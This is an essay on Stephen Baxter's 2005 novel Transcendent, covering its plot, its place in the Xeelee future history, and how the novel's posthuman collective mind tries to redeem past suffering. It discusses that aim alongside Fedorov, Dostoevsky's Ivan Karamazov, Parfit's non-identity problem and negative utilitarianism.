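# Stephen Baxter's novel Transcendent (2005): a posthuman collective mind and the attempt to redeem past suffering

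## What is Transcendent about, and where does it stand in Baxter's work?

*Transcendent* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Stephen Baxter. Gollancz published it in London in autumn 2005, and Del Rey published the American edition that November. It is the third book in the series *Destiny's Children*, after *Coalescent* (2003) and *Exultant* (2004), and it received a Campbell Award nomination in 2006. The chapters alternate between two periods. In 2047, an engineer tries to head off a climate disaster while his dead wife keeps appearing to him. About 500,000 years later, the Transcendence, a collective mind of linked, undying people, recruits a young woman from a much-changed human race. The Transcendence is trying to become something like a god, but regret over the suffering in human history torments it, and it wants to resolve that regret before it takes the last step in its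 transformation.

Baxter was born in Liverpool in 1957 and took a mathematics degree at Cambridge. In an interview in *About the Author*, on his official website, he says that he then took a doctorate in aeronautical engineering but left research because the detail drove him crazy. He writes mostly hard science fiction, whose writers try to keep their inventions consistent with real science. He told Palmer in a 2005 interview that the universe in such stories is "an active character" and crowds out humanity a bit. Yet a surprising amount of *Transcendent* is about one family and its quarrels.

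### Michael Poole, Alia and the woman on the beach

Michael Poole narrates the 2047 story. In the opening chapter, which is on the bookseller Powell's site, he is fifty-two when his brother John calls him home to Florida to help with their mother. The rising sea is turning the state into an archipelago. Cape Canaveral, whose launches he watched as a boy from the beach at the back of the family home, has become a theme park behind a sea wall. He is a nuclear engineer who designs spacecraft engines as a consultant. His wife, Morag, died seventeen years earlier along with their second child, according to the publisher's synopsis on Worlds Without End's *Transcendent* page.

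Dempster's review *Transcendent by Stephen Baxter* (2006) describes a world that has settled for half-measures against the "Die-back", the characters' name for the slow ruin of the environment. Poole accepts them too, until his son Tom nearly dies in an explosion of methane hydrates, ice-like solids that trap methane in frozen ground. Poole then wants to know whether engineering can stop more hydrates from breaking down.

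Meanwhile he sees Morag, who has died. Unlike the visits in an ordinary ghost story, hers began before her death, when he was a child and long before he met her. Perhaps once a month, a tall woman with strawberry-blond hair appeared on the beach behind his parents' house, standing at the water's edge with the low sun behind her. She waved and called, but the surf drowned out her words. He ran after her but never got closer, and when he looked away she was gone.

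Alia lives in the far future. According to BookOwl's synopsis of *Transcendent*, she was born on a starship fifteen thousand light years from Earth. She is posthuman, meaning that her kind descends from humans but has changed in body or mind beyond the present species. Her own people are small and furred, with bodies suited to low gravity. The Commonwealth rules a humanity scattered across the Galaxy and requires everyone to take part in Witnessing. Each person uses a technology that reaches back through time to watch one life from the past, from birth to death. Alia watches the life of Michael Poole.

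The Commonwealth also finds recruits for the Transcendence, and it sends an agent, Reath, to fetch Alia. They spend much of her half of the book travelling from one posthuman world to the next. On a desert planet, Baynix 11, the inhabitants have exchanged their carbon-based bodies for slower silicon ones and look like motionless, man-shaped monoliths. Dempster enjoys this tour but notes that Alia is a passenger on it and takes a while to become active in her own story. She becomes active once she learns what the Transcendence intends. The Goodreads synopsis describes "a vein of madness" in the Transcendence's plans. A group that thinks the attempt at redemption is a mistake attacks Alia's home ship to push her into confronting the collective. She goes back and agrees to find a human being who can enter the Transcendence and argue with it about redemption, and she chooses the man whose life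 she has watched.

For most of the novel, Alia knows Poole intimately, but he has no idea that she exists. Her watching leaves one physical trace in his solar system, the Kuiper Anomaly, an artificial object beyond Pluto that astronomers discover in *Coalescent*. *Transcendent* reveals that the object appeared when Poole was born and has something to do with Alia's connection to him.

The apparition is Morag, though a reader could mistake her for Alia, who takes Morag's shape when she finally comes to Poole and then shows him her own. Poole distinguishes the two in the first chapter. He speaks of "the girl from the future", who is Alia, and then calls the woman on the beach another visitor from the future and identifies her as Morag. He comes to doubt his sanity, but she is not a product of his grief. During a test of his engineering scheme, everyone present sees her and drones record her.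 After a terrorist bombing at the site, she returns in the flesh, which frightens even him.

These visits result from interference in Poole's own time by the far future. Baxter described the book's plan in an essay of November 2005: a highly evolved but flawed mass mind tries to achieve redemption "by meddling with the past", which is our present. The essay now appears in *The Works of Stephen Baxter*, on his official website.

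Poole narrates all this in retrospect, so the first chapter reveals that he will meet the Transcendence. He is also a poor witness. He compares his memory of the contact to a dream that melts as he chases it, and he presents his explanation as his current understanding of what happened. The reader therefore has to learn most of how the collective works through Alia.

### A series about human evolution

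In the same essay, Baxter says that in mid-2001 he proposed the *Destiny's Children* books as three novels under the title "Homo Superior", each set in its own universe and with a different outcome for human evolution. Humans would become drones in one book, child soldiers in another, and the flawed mass mind in the last. The American marketing staff disliked the title and chose "Destiny's Children", which he thought a bit lame. Baxter also made a larger change by placing all three books in the Xeelee Sequence, the future history he had been building since his first published story in 1987. The sequence is named after the Xeelee, an alien species so powerful that it hardly notices humans.

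*Coalescent* follows Michael's uncle, George Poole, to Rome, where he finds that a religious order has survived underground since the fifth century by turning into something like an ant colony. Baxter calls such a society a coalescence. Most members never breed and spend their lives supporting the children of a few mothers. The pattern goes back to Regina, who led the order in the fifth century, banned unnecessary births and left childbearing to a handful of women. She also made it a rule that ignorance is strength, and a member of the hive can keep it going without understanding it. Baxter had been reading about emergence, the way individual decisions add up to systems that no individual controls, from traffic jams to economies. *Exultant* jumps some 25,000 years ahead to a war for the Galaxy that humanity fights with child soldiers. *Transcendent* returns to the Pooles. George is now old,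 and his sister Rosa, who grew up in the Roman hive and left it to become a Catholic priest, helps Michael look into the hauntings.

A review in Strange Horizons finds one conflict running through the three novels: a person against the hive, a soldier against the mass of the army, and finally the human point of view against "the godlike overview". This is a fair reading, but it can make the Transcendence look like a bigger coalescence, and the difference between them matters to the book's argument. The drones in Rome serve a system that has no mind of its own. The Transcendence selects its members one by one, and their joined consciousness is forming a new mind, with purposes it can state and others can dispute.

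SF Encyclopedia's *Baxter, Stephen* entry calls the series probably the best of his later sequences. It also says that transcendence, an escape into some vast bodiless intelligence, has become his standard way to end a story of any size. *Transcendent* raises the possibility of that escape in its first chapter, and its characters argue over what must be given up for it. Dempster thinks newcomers can start here, but it is better to have read at least *Exultant*, and preferably *Coalescent* as well.

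Baxter's interest in evolution came partly from seeing a kangaroo up close in a park near Melbourne in 1999. Its levered hind legs looked to him like alternative bio-engineering, the result of Australia's long isolation. The trip helped lead to *Evolution* (2002), a novel that follows the human line from early mammals, 65 million years ago, to descendants 500 million years from now. In an email interview from autumn 2010, published in the British Science Fiction Association's journal, *Vector* (2011), the interviewer suggested that *Destiny's Children* had brought a biological outlook to a future history that physics had dominated. Baxter agreed that it was an evolutionary saga, but attributed this more to the work he had just been doing than to any plan.

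Baxter said he learned the meaning of time from writing *Evolution*. Three million years is too short to turn a cormorant into a penguin, while sixty million will turn "a squirrelly thing" into an elephant or a whale. On that scale every human institution is insignificant, including his example, the two-thousand-year-old Catholic Church. His early Xeelee stories had used million-year wars casually. In *Destiny's Children* he tried to think through what such a span would involve for a species only about a hundred thousand years old. He said the government running the Galaxy war is really fighting evolution, because its soldiers will diverge into different species over so long a campaign, and that of course it fails.

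Alia's world lies half a million years in the future. That is a sixth of the time that Baxter considers too short for a penguin to evolve, so slow natural selection can hardly have produced a Galaxy of furred spacefarers and silicon monoliths. Some of the change must be deliberate, as it seems to be on Baynix 11, and strange new environments would have put strong selection pressure on the rest. The Commonwealth is harder to explain. By Baxter's own dates it has lasted up to 300,000 years, 150 times the age of the Church that he used to show how little institutions count. He partly explains this by making its founders the "undying", who do not age and so can stay in office.

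### The high-water mark

Those dates come from a timeline of the whole Xeelee Sequence, complete to September 2015, on Baxter's official website. The entries that bear on *Transcendent* are these:

| Date (AD) | Event |
|---|---|
| 476–2005 | *Coalescent*: the first human hive emerges in Rome |
| 2047 | *Transcendent*, the Michael Poole story |
| 3621 | Birth of another Michael Poole |
| 24,973 | *Exultant*: humans conquer the centre of the Galaxy |
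| c. 200,000 onward | The "undying" establish the Commonwealth |
| c. 500,000 | *Transcendent*, Alia's story: "the high-water mark of human destiny" |
| c. 500,000 onward | Mankind's retreat begins and human unity breaks up |
| c. 700,000 onward | The Xeelee Scourge |
| c. 1,000,000 | The Xeelee besiege the solar system, then defeat and imprison mankind |

Readers who look up the hero of *Transcendent* may confuse him with a more famous Michael Poole, whose birth is listed under 3621. That Poole is the wormhole engineer of *Timelike Infinity* (1992) and other early Xeelee books, and Baxter makes him a descendant of the Pooles in *Destiny's Children*. The hero of *Transcendent* was born in the 1990s and is a widower in 2047.

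The timeline mainly changes how the Transcendence looks. In the first chapter Poole leaves its future open: the collective stood on a cusp, and it would either pass into godhood or "subside to defeat" at the hands of a foe he barely glimpsed. He does not name the foe, but in this future history the Xeelee are the obvious candidates. A reader who has seen the dates knows that no human god will turn them back. Humanity's retreat starts at about the time of Alia's story, and half a million years later the survivors are prisoners. SF Encyclopedia's *Xeelee* entry even calls human history a side issue in a war between the Xeelee and another species. This makes it hard to trust the Transcendence's confidence, or its decision to devote so much of its power to the past while an enemy waits in its future.

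The same dates can also be read in its favour. If human power will never be greater than it is now, humanity will never meet an obligation to the dead that it fails to meet now. Poole reports that the Transcendents felt something similar, that they had to resolve their regret before they shed their humanity for good. Their time to act was limited in either case, although they expected to rise beyond being human and the timeline instead has humanity decline.

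The timeline calls for some caution, because both dates are approximate and Baxter does not say whether the fate of the Transcendence causes the retreat or merely coincides with it. The list also dates from ten years after the novel. Long-standing readers would still have known the outcome in 2005, because the stories of the 1990s had already told the beginning and the end of the saga, and Baxter wrote *Destiny's Children* to fill in what he called the "middle bit". He has since reopened the question of the outcome. At Boundary's Edge's *Book Review Transcendent by Stephen Baxter* (2026) explains that the last two Xeelee novels, *Vengeance* (2017) and *Redemption* (2018), rewrite the timeline.

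Baxter said in the 1999 interview on his site that optimism and pessimism depend on timescale, since five million more years for mankind sounds hopeful until one remembers how much longer the universe will last. In 2010 he told Vector that his books had always offered consolation, if a cold one, to people who face extinction knowing that their descendants will become godlike. He was referring to his 1990s novels *Titan* and *Time*. The people of *Transcendent* also have godlike or nearly godlike descendants, but in this book the descendants need consoling.

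## What is the Transcendence, and how does it try to redeem the past?

The Transcendence grows by recruitment. The Commonwealth's agents pick people, who go through an induction and then join a telepathic link. Dempster describes the new mind as arising out of this link. Although it is still forming, the mind is already "shepherding humanity toward an evolutionary apotheosis" (Penguin Random House, 2005), which means it intends to lead the whole species into a divine condition, including the great majority who have not joined.

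Because the members of the Transcendence are undying, guilt that enters their collective mind can stay for good. In an ordinary institution, old concerns fade as people retire or die and their successors care about something else.

The hive in *Coalescent* feels no guilt because it has no single mind to feel it. Baxter says in an essay on his official website that he took the idea for the hive from a conference paper that described the Catholic Church as one. Nobody could have persuaded the Roman hive to change what it did, but the Transcendence can be wrong about its purposes, and somebody can tell it so. The Transcendence is also far more dangerous, because the hive stunts the lives of its own members, while a single will with power over time can threaten everyone who ever lived.

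Members join the Transcendence consciously, though Alia's consent is not quite free. Her family presses her to leave home and become a candidate, and she doesn't learn what the collective intends until she reaches Earth after a long journey.

### The people on the way

That journey shows her how far humanity has diverged. The silicon people of Baynix 11 are the strangest that Dempster describes. A reader on Goodreads mentions others who live in symbiosis with alien organisms, technology and artificial intelligences. Hives also reappear, according to At Boundary's Edge. Humans vary even more elsewhere in the Xeelee Sequence. The people of *Flux* (1993) are ten microns tall and live in the mantle of a neutron star, according to Gary K. Wolfe's essay in Vector. In the same issue, Jonathan McCalmont explains that humans made them to manufacture weapons for a war.

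Baxter told Vector that he has always tried to depict societies shaped by their environments, and it would be odd if those environments didn't shape values too. Someone whose silicon body runs so slowly that he looks like a statue may not mind waiting a century, and may not notice another person's hour of agony until it is over. He and Alia could easily disagree about what is urgent, or what counts as a long life. But having a different body does not prove that someone has different values. Alia is small, furred and born in space, and she understands a twenty-first-century widower well enough to love him.

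At Boundary's Edge asks whether the offshoots of humanity can ever live alongside one another. Baxter's timeline gives little encouragement, since mankind splits around AD 40,000, takes some 50,000 years to reunite, and breaks up again after Alia's time. Besides peaceful coexistence, the Redemption needs a common measure of suffering for all these people and a decision about which of them are human. If the tiny people of *Flux* count, they have a strong claim on any descendant who regrets the past, because other humans created them as expendable labour.

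### Watching

Baxter came to the idea of redemption through the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, with whom he was planning a series of novels. According to Baxter's official website, in January 2001 Clarke sent him part of a 1945 letter from the novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Stapledon argued that a final utopia "must somehow redeem the past" or be less than a utopia. He admitted that he did not know how it could do this, but thought it must at least be aware of the past, so that past lives could have a valued place in its awareness. Baxter had been wondering what people who could do anything might still want, and the letter gave him an answer.

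Witnessing comes close to Stapledon's minimum. Alia follows Poole's life through a device that *Destiny's Children : 3 : Transcendent* (Tucker, 2006) calls a Witnessing Tank, which lets her see him at any age. If everyone does the same for someone, no life is forgotten and nobody's pain goes wholly unseen.

If each person witnesses only one life, the list of unwitnessed lives never gets shorter in a population of steady size, because each watcher takes one life off the list and later adds their own by dying. Witnessing can catch up only if the people alive at one time outnumber everyone who died before the practice began. A humanity spread across the Galaxy might be large enough, and undying recruits help because they never join the list. But the Transcendence's more basic complaint is that observing is not enough, since Alia can know everything that happened to Poole without making him any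 better off.

### Reliving

The Transcendence therefore wants to experience every human life in full, as the person who lived it did. It would then know what each person's pain was like, not just see that they were in pain.

A rough sum, which is not Baxter's, shows the size of the job. The Population Reference Bureau, a research organisation in Washington, estimated in 2022 that about 117 billion people had ever been born. Suppose they lived for thirty years on average, since so many died as small children. Then:

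117 billion lives × 30 years = 3.51 trillion years of experience

That is about 250 times the age of the universe. A mind that could relive a billion lives at once would finish in roughly 3,500 years, which is not long for the undying. But the estimate stops in 2022, and the Transcendence has another half a million years of history to cover. Over that period, a single planet with a constant population of eight billion would add 4,000 trillion years, more than a thousand times the total up to 2022, and the Commonwealth's people live on many planets.

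With enough time and members, the Transcendence might be able to relive that many lives, but the pain is a harder problem. The reasoning here also comes from outside the novel. Call the suffering in all past lives S. If the Transcendence really feels that suffering, the history of the world contains 2S, because S has been felt a second time. If n members each feel all of it separately, the total is (n + 1) × S. The Transcendence could dull the pain, but then it would not be living those lives as their owners did. It would also relive their pleasures, and in happy lives the extra happiness might make up for the extra pain, but the Redemption exists for the sake of the unhappy ones.

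An undying mind that relives a dead woman's pain may also remember it forever, even though her own pain ended when she died. Despite this added suffering, reliving is still a kind of observation, and it does not undo the plague or the war.

### Repairing

One way round this would be to leave history alone and give the dead new lives without the suffering. In the essay on his official website, Baxter considers a version proposed by the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined a far-future intelligence recreating everyone as the universe collapsed. Baxter rejects it because the suffering of the originals would still be "out there" somewhere. Helping the originals themselves would require changing the past.

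Changing the past is possible in the Xeelee Sequence. Baxter points out that any starship that travels faster than light is also a time machine, and in his timeline the Xeelee go back and modify their own evolution. The Transcendence wants to use such power to undo all suffering and to bring into existence every human who could have existed.

There is a case for the second half of that aim, wild as it looks. Preventing a medieval plague would change which couples met and when they conceived. The repaired history would therefore lack many of the people it was supposed to help and have others in their place. Only a history that included every possible person would leave nobody out.

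No history has room for every child who could have been born. Human chromosomes come in 23 pairs, and each parent passes on one from each pair, so a couple can combine theirs in 2⁴⁶ ways, or about 70 trillion, even without counting the shuffling of genes within chromosomes. One couple could therefore have about 600 times as many genetically different children as all the people born up to 2022. The Transcendence has good reason to fear that the task may be too great even for a god.

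### Erasing

If human suffering is too great to redeem, the Transcendence is prepared to reach back and prevent humanity from ever existing, so that no human would have suffered.

Erasing the past would reduce total suffering to zero, but it is hard to see whom this would satisfy. The Transcendence descends from the people whose existence it would prevent, so it would disappear with them. Nobody would be left who had been redeemed or who could feel that amends had been made. Erasing the past also raises the usual time-travel paradox, since a mind that never existed cannot have erased anyone. In the essay, Baxter says that wiping out the past would be "morally vacuous".

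The plan also removes an old comfort in Baxter's fiction, that people facing extinction will have godlike descendants. He called this a "cold consolation" when he spoke to Vector in 2010, and named Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) as a big influence. In that novel, the children of the last ordinary humans merge into a vast mind and leave their parents behind. The parents lose nearly everything, but they have at least been the beginning of something. In *Transcendent*, the godlike descendants might themselves cause the extinction, and reach so far back in time that nobody would have been the beginning of anything.

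### Why would such a mind feel regret?

Some readers find the premise implausible. One Goodreads reviewer asked in 2018 why a future group intelligence would care about past human suffering at all, and found the idea too religious to take seriously. Another reviewer, in 2019, accepted that the novel rejects the Transcendence's reasoning but complained that such an advanced humanity should not have fallen for it, while conceding that humans have always fallen for worse.

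Redemption is a religious theme, and Baxter says it appealed to him as an echo of his Catholic past. But the novel also gives the Transcendence reasons for seeking it that readers can understand without being religious.

The Transcendence is not yet a god, and it still feels what the book description printed with Tucker's review calls "a very human regret". Its members come from a civilisation that assigns every person a dead stranger, whose life they watch from birth to death. Alia knows Poole's griefs better than his brother does. A mind made up of such people will have immense sympathy for the dead but no way of helping them. Witnessing was supposed to ease the regret, but it probably makes it worse.

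The Transcendence's power makes its regret worse. Nobody blames a historian for failing to save the victims of the Black Death, because the historian can do nothing for them. A mind that can reach into the past no longer has that excuse. Every death it could have prevented begins to look like one it allowed, and the number of such deaths grows as it becomes more capable. On this view, the Transcendence feels regret because it is advanced, and the 2019 reviewer has this backwards.

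This explains why the Transcendence feels as it does. It explains less well why a brilliant mind, having found that watching is not enough, keeps seeking larger remedies instead of concluding that none exists. Perhaps doubt has little chance to arise, because the Commonwealth selects the members, all of them grew up with Witnessing, and they think together once they have joined.

### The opposition

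Alia is one of the doubters. Upset by what she has learned on Earth, she goes home to the starship *Nord*. Opponents of the Redemption have attacked the ship to make her confront the Transcendence.

Attacking a recruit's home is an ugly way to argue, and it adds to the suffering the Transcendence regrets, but it has a grim logic. The Commonwealth makes Witnessing compulsory and chooses who may join the collective, so opponents have little hope of being heard from outside. A recruit with misgivings can raise their objection from within, and the attack makes it hard for her to stay out of the dispute.

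She agreed to look for a human from the past to make the case, though she could presumably have made it herself. But like the Transcendents, she grew up in a world that treats the past as something to watch and mourn. Someone from the past would have lived one of the lives in question without knowing that anyone regretted it. He would also have a direct interest in the result, since repairing history might replace him with someone else and erasing humanity would certainly erase him.

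Poole is the obvious choice for Alia because he is the one she knows, but he is hardly representative. He has lost a wife and a child, but he has also had a long education, a profession and a son who survived. A slave in a Roman mine might have answered the Transcendence differently, and the many millions who died in infancy could not have answered.

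## Can past suffering be redeemed, and should anyone try?

Alia persuades Michael Poole to face the Transcendence, and after a period of adjustment he contacts it. He can see both sides. He forgives the Transcendents for meddling with the past, asks them to give up the Redemption, and returns to his own time. In the far future, the Transcendence then collapses and Witnessing ends.

The collapse makes sense given the Transcendence's own goal. According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, it can achieve true Transcendence only by redeeming the pain of every human who has lived and died. If it gives up on redemption, it cannot become a god. It is less clear whether Poole had any authority to ask it to give up.

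### What Poole can forgive

Normally, only the person who was wronged can forgive the wrong. Poole can at least forgive the meddling, because an apparition of his wife, Morag, had followed him since childhood and then came back in the flesh. But Morag, whom the interference brought back from the dead, might have had more to forgive than he did.

The Transcendence is tormented by regret for plagues and wars it did not cause, not by its meddling. Nobody can forgive it for them because it is not guilty of them. The dead could at most release it from a duty to help them. Poole can do this for himself, but not for a child who died of plague. If he would rather keep the life he had, including its griefs, the Transcendence should not repair it for his sake.

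Dostoevsky raises this difficulty in *Rebellion*, a chapter of *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, about a general who had his hounds kill an eight-year-old serf boy in front of his mother because the boy had hurt a dog's paw with a stone. Ivan says the mother may forgive the general for her own suffering, but has no right to forgive him for her son's, even if the boy himself were to forgive him. If Ivan is right, an engineer can hardly speak for the billions of people who died before he was born.

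Alyosha answers that one being can forgive everything, "all and for all", because Christ gave his innocent blood for everyone. The Transcendence's plan to relive every life looks like an attempt to earn a similar right to forgive. It would even answer another of Ivan's complaints, that nobody else can know how much he suffers "because he is another and not I". But knowing a person's pain exactly does not give anyone the right to speak for her. Reliving a dead woman's pain also does nothing for her, whereas Alyosha believes that Christ's sacrifice helped the people it was meant to save.

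Poole's refusal is better justified than his forgiveness. One person who is glad to have existed is enough to show that the Transcendence lacks humanity's permission to erase humanity, whereas releasing it from a duty to the dead would require all of them to agree. His plea is therefore a strong argument against erasing the past, and a fairly strong one against rewriting it, since a new history might not include him. It is a much weaker argument against a plan that would help the dead and take nothing from him.

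### A duty to the dead

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian, wanted humanity to resurrect everyone who had ever died. His friends published his main work, *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, after his death. As Dumsday (2020) explains in *Sergius Bulgakov's Critique of N. F. Fedorov's Technologized Resurrection*, Fedorov regarded death as the most general of all evils and concluded that the supreme task was to reverse it. Scientists would have to learn to stop people dying and to rebuild the bodies of everyone already dead. He thought God wanted this and expected humans to do the work without miracles. The risen would need more room than the Earth has, so humanity would settle other planets, and Fedorov seems to have wanted to adapt human bodies to those planets rather than adapt the planets to humans.

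Alia's small, furred people would have fitted his scheme well, but this is only a resemblance, since Baxter traces his own interest in redeeming the past to Stapledon's letter.

Fedorov argued that the living owe the dead more than remembrance. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) sets his argument in the context of the great famines of the late nineteenth century. Fedorov thought that believers in progress treat each generation as a step towards the next and then look down on those who came before. He called this "generational egoism" and said that the truly human task was to save the victims of progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov* explains why he thought remembrance was not enough. Another person can replace a citizen or a team-member, but nobody can replace someone we love, and a memory of the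 dead is not the person. By that standard, Witnessing fulfils none of the obligation to the dead.

He also rejected any salvation that would leave sinners in torment and the righteous in "an eternal contemplation of these torments". He evidently saw that the righteous would then be in a kind of hell too. An undying mind that relived all the pain of history would be putting itself in a similar hell.

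One objection is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. In Dumsday's account, Fedorov replied that the number of people who have died does not prove that death is inevitable, and that assuming that it is would mean abandoning our duty to our ancestors. This is a fair answer to someone who gives up without trying, but it doesn't justify devoting the whole of civilisation to the attempt, because the living also need help and we know that we can help them. Fedorov partly allowed for this by making the control of rainfall, to prevent famine, one of the earlier stages of his project.

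Five years before *Transcendent*, Baxter published *The Light of Other Days* (2000), a novel written from a synopsis by Clarke, in which people do recover the dead. *Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology* (Prisco, 2015) describes how the novel's scientists use microscopic wormholes to see any place at any time. They then combine this with brain-reading technology to copy people from the past and upload them to the present. Prisco considers this an achievement of Fedorov's vision but doesn't suggest that Baxter or Clarke got the idea from Fedorov.

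The people in that book begin by watching, like Alia, but they eventually become able to help those they watch. They could give the serf boy the years that the general took from him. He could also decide for himself whether to forgive the general, which avoids Ivan's objection about the mother. His terror in front of the hounds would still have happened, which is Baxter's objection to Tipler's version of resurrection, but that would be a poor reason to refuse him the rest of his life. Compensation does not cancel an injury, but courts routinely award it and injured people are usually glad to have it.

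A more serious worry is whether the copy would be the boy at all. Turchin's *Back to the Future*, a non-fiction proposal for curing past suffering, assumes that a copy is as good as the original. The proposal is that a benevolent artificial intelligence in the far future would take a moment of someone's agony and create, say, a thousand versions of the next moment in which the pain has eased. If all of these are equally continuations of the same person, the sufferer should expect the pain to ease, at odds of about a thousand to one. The machine would have no record of most people who ever lived, so it would have to do this for every possible person. Turchin thus arrives at much the same impossible-sounding population as the Transcendence.

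Even if we grant the assumption about copies, one continuation of the agony goes on as before. The thousand others add relief without removing any pain. A sufferer might reasonably welcome those odds, but a mind that wanted the pain never to have happened would be no closer to its goal.

### Ivan returns his ticket

Ivan's main argument is that a future harmony cannot make up for such suffering. He confines himself to children, because adults have "eaten the apple" and share in the world's guilt. He grants that a final harmony may come, in which the dead rise, the mother embraces the general, and everyone understands what it was all for, and that he might join in the praise. But he hands back his ticket in advance, because the harmony is not worth the tears of one tortured child. Punishing the torturers would not help, since the children have already suffered. He then asks Alyosha whether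 he would agree to make all of humanity happy if it meant torturing one baby to death, and Alyosha says he would not.

The Transcendence partly agrees with Ivan. He says that the tears "must be atoned for, or there can be no harmony", which could serve as the Transcendence's own reason for putting off godhood. But Ivan thinks atonement is impossible and gives up the harmony, while the Transcendence keeps looking for a way to atone. Poole in effect asks it to take Ivan's side. Ivan, though, returns only his own ticket and tells Alyosha that he wants to live, whereas the Transcendence would return everyone's ticket by erasing humanity.

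The best reply to Ivan, at least for those who don't share Alyosha's faith, is that happiness can follow suffering without being its purpose. A widow who remarries after a war does not have to approve of the war, even if she would never have met her second husband without it. Ivan is mainly objecting to a creator who planned the child's torment. People who come later did not plan it, and they can enjoy their lives without declaring that it was worth it.

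This clears Alia's parents of blame, but perhaps not the Transcendence. Once it can change the past, leaving the boy to the hounds becomes its decision, and it starts to look like the architect in Ivan's question. It then needs a reason to leave history alone.

### Repairing history for someone else

One reason comes from *The Non-Identity Problem*, an excerpt from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit claims that if someone had not been conceived within about a month of when they were, they would never have existed, because a different egg and sperm would have produced someone else. Even a change of social policy affects when people conceive, so Parfit thinks that after a century or two, nobody in a community would have been born without the change.

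If the Transcendence prevented the Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347, people already alive then would benefit. But by about 1550, everyone in Europe would be someone who never existed in the original history.

The problem gets worse if the Transcendence tries to repair all past suffering. If it starts with the earliest humans, its first repair helps them but replaces almost everyone who came after. If it starts with recent history and works backwards, each new repair removes the people it has just helped.

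Parfit says only that his claim is true in fact, not that it is necessarily true, so a mind of unlimited power could get around it. It could remove the plague and still bring the same egg and sperm together at every conception. But it would also have to unite couples who met only because of a war, without the war, and induce parents to have a child they conceived only because an earlier one had died. The same people would then be born, but into a history that the mind had arranged down to the cell. Turchin suggests sending a tiny robot through a wormhole to record people secretly and upload them when their pain becomes unbearable. This might leave later conceptions undisturbed, but it again assumes that the copy is the same person as the original.

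*Sorry, Time Travellers*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the orthodox view among philosophers that changing the past is impossible, although someone might travel to a parallel universe that had matched ours until they arrived. Repairing the past this way would add a happier history alongside the old one, whose victims would still have suffered just as much. Baxter's future history allows real changes to the past, so the Transcendence has to face the problem of replacement.

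Parfit argues that a choice can have bad effects even if it is worse for nobody. He imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. If she waited several years, she would have a different child and could give it a better start. Her decision is not worse for the child she has, whose life is worth living and who would otherwise not exist, but Parfit thinks it would be better if she waited. He proposes that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. He adds that a bad outcome is just as bad when it is worse for nobody in particular as when it is worse for someone.

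By this standard, a rewritten past would be an improvement if it had the same number of people but happier ones. So under Parfit's argument the Transcendence's repairs could still do some good, but they would not be redemption, because the Transcendence set out to make amends to particular people and would have replaced them with others. Fedorov, who thought kin irreplaceable, could not have accepted this.

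Parfit also describes a letter to *The Times* responding to a politician who had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The writer was a middle-aged man whose mother had been fourteen when she had him. He conceded that his early years had been hard, but said his life was now well worth living, and he was outraged at the implication that it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit agrees with the politician about which outcome is better, but doubts that anyone can object to the mother's decision on the man's behalf, since the man could waive any right he had to a better start. Poole could say much the same to the Transcendence about his own life.

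### A painless end

The final option, preventing humanity from existing, closely resembles a case that the philosopher R. N. Smart used against Karl Popper. Popper had suggested that ethics should aim to minimize avoidable suffering rather than maximize happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People who go on living will suffer to some degree, so a ruler who cares only about reducing suffering has a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought this would plainly be wicked and concluded that the principle must be wrong.

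Smart's "benevolent world-exploder" might violate Popper's two other principles, which were to tolerate the tolerant and to allow no tyranny. Smart answered that we oppose even kindly tyrants largely because they lead to misery in the long run. That reason would not apply here, because the weapon would leave no one alive to suffer.

The Transcendence initially differs from the ruler because it wants every possible human to exist, which nobody who cared only about suffering would want. It comes to share the ruler's outlook because it cannot bear to leave any suffering unredeemed, and by then it no longer considers the good in people's lives.

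Defenders of negative utilitarianism, the view that only suffering counts, can reply that traditional utilitarians, who try to maximise happiness minus suffering, must sometimes approve of killing everyone too. Knutsson (2017) points out that they would have to do so if the killer could replace us with beings who were even slightly happier in total. A negative utilitarian would at least be killing to prevent something bad, which Knutsson finds less objectionable than killing to increase happiness.

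This is a good answer to a traditional utilitarian, but someone who thinks both killings are wrong can accept all of it. It creates a second difficulty for the Redemption. The Transcendence resembles Smart's ruler when it plans to erase humanity, and Knutsson's killer when it plans to repair history, since the repair would replace the people of the old history with happier ones.

### Three lives

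A small invented example shows where these views differ. It makes the large assumption that we can measure the good and the suffering in a life on one scale.

| Life | Good | Suffering | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | +60 |
| B | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| C | 60 | 10 | +50 |
| Total | 170 | 80 | +90 |

Erasing all three removes 80 units of suffering and 170 of good. A negative utilitarian approves because only the suffering counts. A traditional utilitarian objects to the net loss of 90, but would erase B alone, since that raises the total from 90 to 110 if the other two lives stay the same. B might disagree, just as the man who wrote to *The Times* did not judge his life by subtracting its hard years from the rest.

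Fedorov would bring B back. If B's second life contained 20 units of good and no suffering, the good and suffering across B's two lives would balance, and the total would again be 110 with nobody erased. The negative utilitarian would see no improvement, because the suffering would still be 80. Ivan would ask whether anyone had arranged B's suffering to make A and C happy. If so, no increase in their happiness would reconcile him to it, but that would be a reason to refuse the bargain rather than to erase the people in it.

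Now suppose that the good and suffering in all three lives are evenly spread, and someone painlessly kills all three people halfway through. This prevents 85 units of good and 40 of suffering, but the other 40 units of suffering have already happened. The negative utilitarian still approves of the killing, but would prefer that they had never lived. For the traditional utilitarian, killing them means a net loss of 45 units and their never having lived means a net loss of 90, so erasing them is twice as bad as murdering them in mid-life.

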